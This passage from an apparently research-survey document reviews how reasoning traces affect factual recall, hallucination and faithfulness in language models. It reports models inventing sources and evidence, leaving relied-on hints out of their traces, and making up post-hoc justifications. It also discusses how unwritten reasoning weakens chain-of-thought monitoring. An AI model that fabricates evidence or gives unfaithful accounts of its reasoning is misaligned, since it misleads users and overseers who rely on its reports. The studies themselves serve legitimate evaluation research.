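Filtering out traces with false facts should improve accuracy whether or not the facts cause the errors. Gekhman and colleagues, who had already tried keeping only the traces that state facts, also simulated keeping only those whose facts are all correct. These are the percentages of correct answers:

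| Traces kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Those that state facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3 | 59.8 |

On SimpleQA Verified, about two-thirds of the improvement comes from requiring traces to state any facts at all. Gekhman and colleagues see the simulation more as a guide for training, which could reward traces for stating correct facts. It is not a practical way to answer closed-book questions, because a system that can search the web for every intermediate fact could look up the answer instead.

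Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require checking the facts. When reasoning led a Qwen3 model to overturn a correct direct answer on TriviaQA, the trace often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". This suggests that these expressions of doubt led the model to abandon the correct answer, although the same phrases may be just as common in traces that correct a wrong one.

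Their method, MARGO, uses reinforcement learning and scores reasoning attempts and direct answers to the same question in one group. Each attempt gets a reward of roughly +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and training favours attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time when it answers directly and 50 percent of the time when it reasons first. The average rewards are 0.6 and 0, so a group with equal numbers of each has an average of 0.3. A correct reasoning attempt is then 0.7 above the average, compared with 1.0 in a group of only reasoning attempts. Wang and colleagues report that MARGO improved factual reliability in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

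### What happens when models think for longer

Zhao and colleagues measured how longer reasoning affects both right and wrong answers. They tested 14 reasoning models on 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from the parametric section of the FACTS tests and 824 from FRAMES, whose questions usually combine several facts. To lengthen the reasoning, they raised the model's effort setting, gave it a larger token budget or, for some open-weight models, added "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped reasoning. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

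Accuracy mostly stayed flat as reasoning increased. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed on any test. The clearest exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The smallest budgets had often cut off their reasoning. Raising the budget further, to 2,048 tokens, brought no more improvement.

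Wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. It fell for two models, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

Both changes came mainly from shifts in how often the models answered. Of the SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly at high effort but not at low effort, it had declined 95 percent at low effort. When longer reasoning removed one of Grok-3 mini's errors on the same test, the model declined the question 93 percent of the time and answered it correctly in the rest.

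Part of this is arithmetic. Every question ends up right, wrong or declined, so if accuracy stays flat while wrong answers rise by 25 points, declined questions must fall by 25 points. A weak model also has few correct answers that could become wrong. GPT-OSS-20B answered only 3.5 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly in Ma and Hewitt's test, so it must have declined nearly all the questions it did not get wrong.

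### What a single accuracy score hides

Here is an invented model that answers 100 questions twice, with short and with long reasoning:

| Outcome | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong | 25 | 50 |
| Declined | 55 | 30 |
| Share of attempted answers that are right | 44% | 29% |

Accuracy is 20 percent both times, but the number of wrong answers has doubled. The simplest explanation is that the model became more willing to answer, attempting 25 questions it had declined before and getting them all wrong.

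The same totals could also result from changes in the answers themselves. The model might have switched to wrong answers on all 20 questions it originally got right, and answered 25 questions it had declined, getting 20 right and five wrong. It would still finish with 20 right, 50 wrong and 30 declined. Only a question-by-question comparison can distinguish these two cases.

Confidence can also change, but it is harder to observe. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence is above some threshold. Longer reasoning could lead to more answers by raising its confidence or by lowering the threshold, and the counts in the table would be the same either way. Telling which happened would require measuring confidence at each reasoning length, using the model's stated probability of being right, for example, or how often it repeats the same answer across samples.

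OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for two of the company's small reasoning models. o4-mini was slightly more accurate, answering 24 percent of the questions correctly compared with 22 percent for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini was wrong on 75 percent and declined to answer 1 percent, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26 percent and declined 52 percent.

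OpenAI argues that tests which score only accuracy encourage such guessing. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point, but it scores nothing if it declines to answer. The accompanying research paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for a person's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

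### Becoming surer of a wrong date

Zhao and colleagues also read gpt-oss-20b's traces to see why it attempted more questions. In one example, they asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI. At low effort, the model listed 2011, 2012 and 2014 as possibilities and then declined to answer. At high effort, its trace went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure" after describing a CV and an official list that supposedly gave that year. It answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993.

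Zhao and colleagues compare this to *confirmation bias*, the human tendency to look for support for what one already believes. The trace also shows how a false fact can rule out the right answer, in this case 1993. Before settling on 2005, the model wrote that the AAAI had named its first fellows in 2001. Correcting that statement might not have been enough, since none of the model's guesses at low effort was close either.

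A model can invent more explicit evidence than this. Zhao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how much bond Jeffrey Epstein posted when a Florida jail released him in July 2006. With a budget of 256 tokens, the model declined to answer. With 512 tokens, it answered $2 million. The summary of its reasoning described several news organisations agreeing on that figure, although the model had no access to any of them. The reference answer is $3,000.

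More systematic evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who located where each wrong final answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's traces. On SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared on average 45.7 percent of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2 percent at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2 and 26.3 percent. The wrong answers also recurred more often in the longer traces.

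But an answer that appears earlier as a share of the trace may still appear after more tokens. If a low-effort trace has 100 tokens and a high-effort one has 800, those SimpleQA percentages correspond to about token 46 and token 138. The measurements do show that the model writes much more text after it first mentions the wrong answer. Showing confirmation bias would also require a comparison with correct answers, which may appear just as early and recur just as often. *Martingale Score*, by He and colleagues, offers broader support for confirmation bias, since most of the models it covers became surer of whatever they already leaned towards.

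Zhao and colleagues also tried spending the extra computation on separate attempts, sampling up to 15 responses to each question from five models and taking the most common answer. Accuracy again changed little for most models, but wrong answers became less common in all five, mostly because the models declined to answer more often. This could happen if wrong guesses differ from one attempt to the next. For example, if five of 15 responses are "I don't know" and the other ten name ten different years, "I don't know" is the most common answer. Separate attempts also can't build on each other's false statements, as later sentences in a single long trace can build on earlier ones.

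### Some reasoning and more reasoning

These results seem to conflict with the finding that reasoning improves recall because the studies made different comparisons. Gekhman and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compared more reasoning with less. Zhao and colleagues also tested six models with reasoning off, or at a minimal setting that produced no reasoning tokens, and found that a small amount of reasoning usually helped. The table gives percentages of the SimpleQA questions, with the percentage declined calculated from the other two.

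| Model | Right, without → with | Wrong, without → with | Declined, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 |

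GPT-5 doubled its accuracy with an average of 477 reasoning tokens. At a higher effort setting, it used about ten times as many tokens, but a score combining accuracy with reliability on attempted questions stayed at around 52 percent. This is probably because a short trace recovers most of the stored facts the model can reach. The weights probably hold little information about the remaining facts, so more text gives the model more chances to become confident in a wrong answer without bringing it closer to the right one.

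This tendency has exceptions. On SimpleQA Verified, DeepSeek's V4-Pro gained much more from raising its thinking level from high to maximum than from switching thinking on.

The table also shows that reasoning has no consistent effect on how often models answer. Three models declined more often with it and three less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose by almost 10 points, but much of the gain came from answering more often. It attempted 71 percent of the questions instead of 42 percent, and the share of its attempted answers that were right rose only from 30 to 32 percent. The extra questions were presumably harder, so the steady share still suggests some improvement in recall.

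This matters for the wider case that reasoning improves recall, because Gekhman and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the same model and their scores do not separate declined questions from wrong answers. Some of the gains they measured could come from the model declining fewer questions. This problem affects the results of Calderon and colleagues less, because they leave refusals out of each question's grade.

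### Reasoning and abstention elsewhere

Reasoning can make the same model abstain less in one study and more in another. In the table above, Claude Sonnet 4 declined less often with reasoning. In the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), it declined about 15 percent of factual questions with reasoning and 7.7 percent without. When it declined a question only with reasoning, the trace usually began with a remark that the question might need a search. Different prompts may explain why the studies disagree. Zhao and colleagues told Claude to use its entire thinking budget when reasoning was on, which may have made it less likely to stop at "I don't know".

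Training models to reason seems to make them worse at declining questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that such training improved accuracy but reduced abstention on questions with false assumptions or missing information. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds a similar weakness and adds that seven reasoning models wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. Recognizing an unanswerable question differs from recognizing a forgotten fact, though, because a model can sometimes spot a missing premise by reading the question carefully.

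*PhantomBench* (2026) uses questions about things that do not exist. This is closer to recall because a model has to detect that it has nothing stored. Reasoning models invented more details than ordinary models, but a larger reasoning budget did not make this worse. GPT-OSS-20B did better at medium effort than at low effort, whereas Zhao and colleagues found many more errors when they raised its effort on SimpleQA. The two results are hard to compare because the model often ran out of tokens before it finished in *PhantomBench* at medium and high effort.

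Developers have reported the same trade-off between successive models. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) compares o3 with an earlier reasoning model, o1, on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. o3 was right on 59 percent and wrong on 33 percent, while o1 was right on 47 percent and wrong on 16 percent. If both rates cover all the questions, o3 attempted 92 percent of them and o1 attempted 63 percent, and the additional answers added 12 percentage points to the right answers and 17 to the wrong ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gives more right and more wrong answers. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error.

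The best model therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Artificial Analysis calculates the net score on *AA-Omniscience* by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 is right most often, on 68 percent of the questions, and its net score of 46 implies that it is wrong on about 22 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. That score and its published hallucination rate imply that it is right on only about 59 percent of the questions but wrong on about 5 percent.

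## Whether the written reasoning determined the answer

A model that writes a reasoning trace before answering might have given the same answer whatever it wrote. In that case, the answer was settled before the writing began, and the trace is *post-hoc* reasoning. Otherwise, a different trace could have led to a different answer.

An answer a to question q is settled if P(a | q, r) is high for every trace r the model is likely to write, and depends on the trace if this probability varies. Many answers will fall in between. For example, if the probability of 2018 ranges from 0.60 to 0.95 across a model's traces, 2018 is the most likely answer from the start, but the model can still give another year.

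Answers settled before the reasoning begins should be most common on recall questions. A network can look up a fact in one forward pass, so the answer may be available as soon as the question ends, which is very unlikely for a long multiplication. When Qwen3-8B answered a TriviaQA question correctly with reasoning in Wang and colleagues' tests, it also answered correctly without reasoning about four times in five. The written reasoning may have added nothing to those answers. In the remaining fifth, the answer changed, but the cause could have been the extra computation or random sampling rather than the words.

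### Five tests on one recall question

Suppose two models are asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. Both write the same three sentences: Pennington was a chemist who worked on refrigerating food, the Hall inducted her long after her death, and the year was 2018. The table gives invented figures for how often each model answers 2018 when it has only part of that reasoning.

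| Part of the trace kept | Model with a settled answer | Model that depends on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 30% |
| First sentence | 95% | 40% |
| First two sentences | 96% | 65% |
| All three sentences | 98% | 97% |

This is a *truncation* test, in which researchers cut the trace after each sentence, ask for the answer immediately and compare it with the answer after the full trace. They can learn little from the last row, because the third sentence states the year and either model can copy it. The rise in the right-hand column shows that something about the first two sentences matters, but it could be their length. Comparing them with filler of the same length would test this. A model that has learned to answer after complete traces may also do badly after a cut one because the input is unusual, which would make its answers seem to depend on the trace more than they normally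 do.

A flat column is also ambiguous, because a model might be able both to recall 2018 directly and to work it out from the trace. Removing the trace would then leave the answer unchanged even if the model normally uses it.

To test whether a model uses its written reasoning, researchers insert an error into it. For example, they change "long after her death" to "during her lifetime", let the model continue writing from there, and check whether its answer moves to an earlier year. If it does, the model is using the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the changed sentence may have had no effect, or the model may have corrected the error, which would also be a way of using the reasoning.

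In a paraphrase test, another model rewords the trace without changing its meaning. The settled model should still answer 2018, and so should the dependent model if it relies on the meaning. The test therefore can't distinguish between them, but it can detect an effect of the exact wording. Exact wording mattered a great deal for recall in one of the small models that Jang and colleagues trained.

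Researchers can also replace the trace with one from a different question, such as when the Hall inducted another inventor. If the answer was already settled, the swap should not change it. A change to the other inventor's year would suggest that the model takes its answer from the trace, while a change to a random year might only mean that the irrelevant text confused it. Brauer and colleagues had to make a similar distinction when they swapped the internal states at filler positions between pairs of algebra problems. The swap changed the answer in about 35 percent of pairs, but the model gave the other problem's answer in only 6 percent, so most of the changes came from damage rather than from a transferred answer.

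In the remaining method, researchers leave the written reasoning unchanged and train a probe to predict the model's final answer from its internal states partway through. If the probe can already predict 2018 after the first sentence, the states contain information about that answer, but the model could still change its answer, and the later sentences could still have an effect. These probes also need a fixed set of possible answers, so most of this work uses multiple-choice questions rather than ones that ask for a year or a name.

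### School science and algebra in 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the truncation, error and paraphrase tests on a model with 175 billion parameters. They used eight multiple-choice benchmarks and sampled 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences.

For the truncation test, they plotted how often a shortened trace gave the same answer as the full one, and measured the area above the curve. A score of 0 means that cutting the trace never changed the answer, so low scores suggest post-hoc reasoning. They scored the error test in the same way. These are the results for seven of the tests:

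| Test | Truncation score | Error score | Accuracy without → with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 → 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 → 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 → 71 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 → 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 → 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 → 90 |
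| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 → 96 |

Reasoning changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on the algebra problems but less than 10 percent on the three science tests. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely changed accuracy on nearly all the tests, so the model probably did not rely on the exact wording.

Differences in difficulty between the tests explain much of why traces seem to determine answers in mathematics but not in questions of knowledge. The model already answered 96 percent of the ARC Easy questions correctly without a trace, which left little for a trace to change. Lanham and colleagues also tested models of several sizes on addition, where they could vary the difficulty without changing the subject. The answer was more often the same with and without reasoning when the sums were easier and when the model was larger, so reasoning can look post-hoc in easy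 arithmetic as well as in school science.

Consistent with this, *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models gave the same answer with and without reasoning mostly on questions where they already strongly favored one answer. A model's answer should therefore look settled before the reasoning starts if the model recalls the fact easily, but not if it can barely recall it. None of the eight tests could check this, because none asked for obscure facts without offering answer options.

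The LogiQA result shows that answers can depend heavily on written reasoning without becoming much more accurate. Reasoning raised accuracy on that test by only one point, yet AQuA was the only test where answers depended more on the traces. The traces must have changed nearly as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

### Reading the answer early in the trace

Reasoning models write much longer traces, so they have more opportunity to settle on an answer long before the end. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared a cleaned version of MMLU, whose questions they describe as mainly needing recall, with GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions that more often need several steps.

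Boppana and colleagues tried to predict the model's final answer at many points in each reasoning trace, using three methods. An *attention probe* combined the model's internal states from all the text so far. A truncation test made the model choose an option immediately. Another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer the model had indicated, if any. If the probe can predict the answer well before Gemini can identify it from the text, the model is writing as though the question were still open when its internal states already favour one option. The researchers call such reasoning *performative*.

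On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model arrived at it.

| Model | Test | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
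|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is stark for DeepSeek-R1 and milder for GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote some performative reasoning even on the hard questions.

One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. Before DeepSeek-R1 wrote anything, the probe predicted option B with more than 90 percent confidence. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction didn't change. On another MMLU question, about the output of a line of Python code, the probe also reached 90 percent confidence in option B. At step 38 the model began discussing a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the answer in its text and the probe's prediction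 changed. So a confident early prediction from the probe does not guarantee the final answer, even on MMLU, where most answers look settled.

The probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or above throughout 215 of 522 MMLU traces. In those traces, the model reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realization about half as often per step as in the others. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that such remarks usually reflect real uncertainty. They also estimated that stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95 percent confidence, and using the probe's prediction as the answer, would keep 97 percent of the accuracy on MMLU and use 68 percent fewer tokens.

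It is uncertain how much of this applies to questions of pure recall. MMLU is multiple choice, so its answers may settle sooner than they would on SimpleQA, and many of its questions need calculation. The comparison also covers only easy questions that mostly need recall and hard questions that mostly need reasoning, so it includes no hard recall questions. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning improved answers to hard recall questions, including those that need only a single fact, so those answers cannot all have been settled before the reasoning was written.

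Forcing the model to answer at the very start of a trace produces a direct answer, which is wrong on the hard recall questions that matter most here. A probe might still predict the right answer at that point, as probes sometimes did in *Inside-Out* for answers that the models never produced. If so, the trace would be helping the model express an answer that its internal states already indicated.

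### What a probe may be picking up

Just before a model writes a name, its internal state has to contain whatever produces that name, so a probe that succeeds there may be detecting the next word rather than a conclusion. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separated the two by training one probe to predict the candidate that a model would mention next and another to predict its final answer, using the same internal states.

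The first tests used artificial logic puzzles with several candidate answers, and applied probes to the model's internal state just before it mentioned a wrong candidate. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe predicted which candidate the model would mention next with 96.6 percent accuracy, but the probe for the final answer was right only 22.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent for guessing. A probe trained only at the points where the model was about to write its answer would have been highly accurate, and researchers might have mistaken that accuracy for evidence of an early decision.

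Qwen3-8B gave the opposite result on MMLU, where its final answer was easier to predict than the next option it would mention. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the probe predicted the final answer correctly about 40 percentage points more often than always guessing the most common letter would. When the final answer was wrong, the probe predicted that answer 80 percent of the time and the correct one only 12 percent, so it was tracking the model's choice rather than the correct answer. This supports Boppana and colleagues' reading of MMLU. But on questions where Han and colleagues could compare the probe's accuracy before and after the model first mentioned its final answer, accuracy rose from 73 to 90 percent, so some answers may still have been undecided before that mention.

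In another of their attempts, a probe on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B found no early answers. A quarter of the way through the trace, it predicted the final letter 29.4 percent of the time, barely better than the 26.7 percent from always guessing the most common letter. That model is much smaller than the ones Boppana and colleagues used, and the probe could use only 64 tokens of text at a time, so the result may reflect the probe's limits more than the model's behavior.

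Han and colleagues also tried to change the answers by intervening in the network. Their main method failed its own check. In an exploratory version on the logic puzzles, they replaced one internal state to make Qwen3.5-4B mention a different candidate next, which worked 70 percent of the time. The final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent when they left the states alone. Mentioning a wrong candidate evidently did little harm in puzzles whose solution follows from the prompt. The answer to a recall question can't be worked out from the prompt, so a wrong name could be harder to correct.

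### Stronger models need the trace less

Larger models tend to reach their answers earlier. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, the probe for the smallest distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, while the probe for the full 671-billion-parameter model was accurate almost immediately. Similarly, Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's on seven of their eight tests.

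OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this kind of trend to pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Models that predict text better after pretraining reason better without writing anything down, and some changes to the network's design also improve unwritten reasoning. OpenAI is concerned that this will make it harder to oversee models by reading their traces. The finding is about reasoning, but if unwritten recall improves too, a growing share of answers to factual questions will be determined before the trace begins, and writing will help only on increasingly obscure questions.

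### Traces that leave out what moved the answer

Even when a trace affects the answer, it may not accurately describe how the model reached that answer. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it does. Miles Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration of unfaithful traces in 2023. As Lanham and colleagues describe it, the prompts contained worked examples that favoured a particular answer. The model's answers followed this bias, but its traces gave other reasons and never mentioned the examples.

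Later studies put hints in the prompt and check whether the trace mentions them. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models often left out hints they had relied on. Brauer and colleagues summarise disclosure rates as often below 20 percent, though much higher in some settings. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints more often than earlier models, but cautions that this does not make them highly faithful.

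The rates at which models acknowledge hints vary so much between studies that no single figure means much. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. It reports 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, compared with the 39 percent Chen and colleagues had reported, and attributes the gap to differences in the hints, the model version and the criteria for counting an acknowledgement.

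A closed-book question contains no hint, so these experiments bear on recall only indirectly. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, which used 4,834 pairs of ordinary factual comparisons, such as "Is the Ajay River located south of Salar de Arizaro?" and the same question with the places reversed. The correct answer is "Yes" for exactly one question in each pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "No" to the first version 198 times out of 200, with reasoning that correctly placed the river in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat in the Southern. It also answered "No" to the reversed version 126 times out of 200. In one of those responses, the stated reason was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

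Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model was far more accurate on one version than on the other and the errors matched a general tendency to answer "Yes" or "No" to that type of question. By this standard, 13.5 percent of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. Claude's rate rose slightly with a much larger budget. With the larger budget, it invented reasons for a "Yes" or "No" on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

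The low rates for reasoning models don't show that their traces determined their answers. This test detects an answer settled in advance only if that answer is wrong for one of the two questions. A model that had both answers settled correctly in advance would pass perfectly, even if its traces had no effect on them.

In one common pattern, models gave different release dates for the same film in the two versions of a question, and each date suited the answer that followed. The model may have been leaning towards "No" from the start and produced a date to fit. But the wording of the question might instead have led it to recall a different date, in which case the trace did determine the answer and the error was in the recall. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but favour the first explanation, partly because probes found some of the lean towards "Yes" or "No" in the models'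 internal states before the reasoning began. Changing the date in the trace and asking for the answer again would be a more direct check, since an answer that was already settled should not change with the date.

### Text that helps without explaining

A trace that leaves out a hint may still have contributed to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that studies of hints label such traces unfaithful too readily. The paper replaces each trace that omits the hint with three dots. If the answer changes, it counts the original trace as faithful, because the model had been using it.

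This is a looser meaning of "faithful", since it requires only that the trace had some effect on the answer. The difference between affecting the answer and explaining it is especially large for recall. Gemini-2.5-Flash's plan to search the web for the year of Pennington's induction did not describe how it found the answer, but writing the plan may still have helped. Conversely, a model asked for the capital of Australia might write that it remembers the answer as Canberra. That would be a fair description of a look-up that was already complete, so deleting the sentence would not change the answer.

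Evidence that traces are unfaithful therefore doesn't show that writing fails to improve recall. That evidence matters more to someone who reads the trace to decide whether to trust the answer. For example, when gpt-oss-20b cited the CV and official list for John Mylopoulos's fellowship, citing them may well have made the wrong date more likely as its final answer. A reader who took the trace as an explanation would think the date came from those two sources, but the model had consulted neither.

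## Telling a recalled answer from one that was worked out

A model's behaviour does not reliably show whether it recalled an answer or worked it out, though people often judge by it because a trace may not explain the answer that follows. A model may have recalled an answer that it gives only when it reasons first, and it may have worked out an answer that it gives at once.

### Two faulty inferences

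Spelled out, the first argument is:

1. A recalled answer depends only on the question and the model's weights.
2. Writing a trace changes neither of them.
3. So writing a trace cannot change a recalled answer.
4. This answer changed when the model wrote a trace, so the model worked it out.

Premise 1 is false, because what a model retrieves depends on all the text so far. In a counterexample from Gekhman and colleagues, repeating "Let me think." in place of a reasoning trace improved Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers to questions about single facts, although that sentence doesn't imply any answer.

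The second argument is:

1. Working out an answer takes several steps.
2. A model can carry out steps only by writing them down.
3. This model wrote nothing before its answer, so it recalled the answer.

Here premise 2 is false, because a network can carry out some steps internally. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt made Claude Opus 4.5 answer arithmetic problems immediately. One was (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), which equals 2034 (// means division rounded down). A program generated the problems at random from six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99, and the model got about 46 percent of them right. Even six such numbers allow more than 60 trillion combinations, so the model cannot have memorised more than a tiny fraction of the answers.

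It also takes some care to make sure that a model answered at once. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, with no reasoning trace. OLMo-3.1-32B still solved 28 percent and DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46 percent when they could continue freely, because they worked the problems out in the answer itself. Both scored zero when they had to complete the phrase "Thus, the answer is".

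### Does success depend on difficulty?

Harder problems usually take more steps, and each step can go wrong, so a model that works out its answers should succeed less often on them. If the model has memorised the answers instead, it should do well on any problem it saw often enough in training, whether easy or hard.

Greenblatt noticed this difference while looking for problems for the filler experiments. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80 to 90 percent on the MATH dataset and on past problems from two well-known American contests, the AIME and the AMC. Its success rate didn't appear to depend on difficulty. Greenblatt then collected 907 mostly easy problems from less familiar sources, including an American middle school contest and Hungarian high school competitions. Without reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved only 45 percent of these, and its success rate fell smoothly as the problems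 got harder. With reasoning it solved about 91 percent, so most of the problems were within its ability.

Greenblatt concluded that the well-known sets were heavily contaminated, meaning that the training data included their questions or answers. This is convincing, although Opus 4.5 itself rated the difficulty of the problems, since its ratings did predict its success on the obscure ones. A more serious concern is that a model scoring close to 90 percent has little room to do worse on hard problems than on easy ones. But AIME problems are much harder than most problems in the new collection, and contamination is the most natural explanation for the model doing so much better on them without written working.

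The check applies to a whole set of problems and cannot show how the model answered any particular one. It also detects whether the model has memorised the answers, not whether it has seen the questions before. Greenblatt suspects that most of the obscure problems are in the training data too, but without the answers beside them.

A question about a single fact has no steps to count, so the closest thing to a measure of its difficulty is how obscure its subject is. Calderon and colleagues found that models recall facts from little-visited Wikipedia pages less often. If a model does worse as subjects become more obscure, but not as questions require more steps, recall is probably what limits it.

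### Completing half a question

Contamination can also show up when a model sees only the beginning of a test question. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first part of mathematics problems and let them continue. One prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which is about when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

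The table gives results for models shown the first 60 percent of each question. MATH-500 is an older test, and the version of LiveMathBench used here was newly released.

| Model | Test | Rest of question reproduced exactly (%) | Correct answer given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 2.0 |
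| Llama3.1-8B | LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had clearly seen much of MATH-500, but it may have recalled the questions and then solved them rather than memorised the answers. A model that fails to complete a question may still know the answer from a differently worded copy.

Some endings are also easy to guess. Given the first 80 percent of each question from the 2025 AIME, Llama3.1-8B completed 10 percent of the questions exactly, even though the contest took place after the model's release. It completed none when given the first 60 percent, so shorter openings make a better test.

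### Questions newer than the model

A model cannot have memorised a question written after its training ended. Given 60 percent of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for six of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 but for none of those from 2025. Comparing scores on old and new questions is a less direct test of memorisation, because the new ones may be harder. They may also closely resemble older problems, and they stop being new when developers train the next model.

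A model has no stored answer to a question about an event that happened after its training, so any correct answer must come from inference or luck. The share of such questions it answers correctly gives a baseline for how often it would answer similar questions about earlier events correctly without recall, provided that the later events are no easier to predict.

Still, a model may not have memorised a question that predates it. DeepSeek-V3.1 came out after the 2025 AIME, yet it scored zero on those problems when it had to answer immediately.

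Randomly generated problems do not require checking whether they were published before the model was trained. *Reasoning or Memorization?* used them to investigate why reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they cannot teach a model mathematics. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced a steady improvement.

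This happens partly because training caps how much a token's probability can rise in one update. With a cap of 1.2 times the old value, a token at 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. A token at 0.85 would have a cap of 1.02, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the cap never restrains it. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen tokens that already have a high probability, and on a contaminated test these often belong to the right answer. Some of the gain also came from learning the expected format. A higher score after training can thus mean that a model produces memorised answers more reliably, much as the models that Yang and colleagues trained did with stored facts.

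### Changing names, numbers and rules

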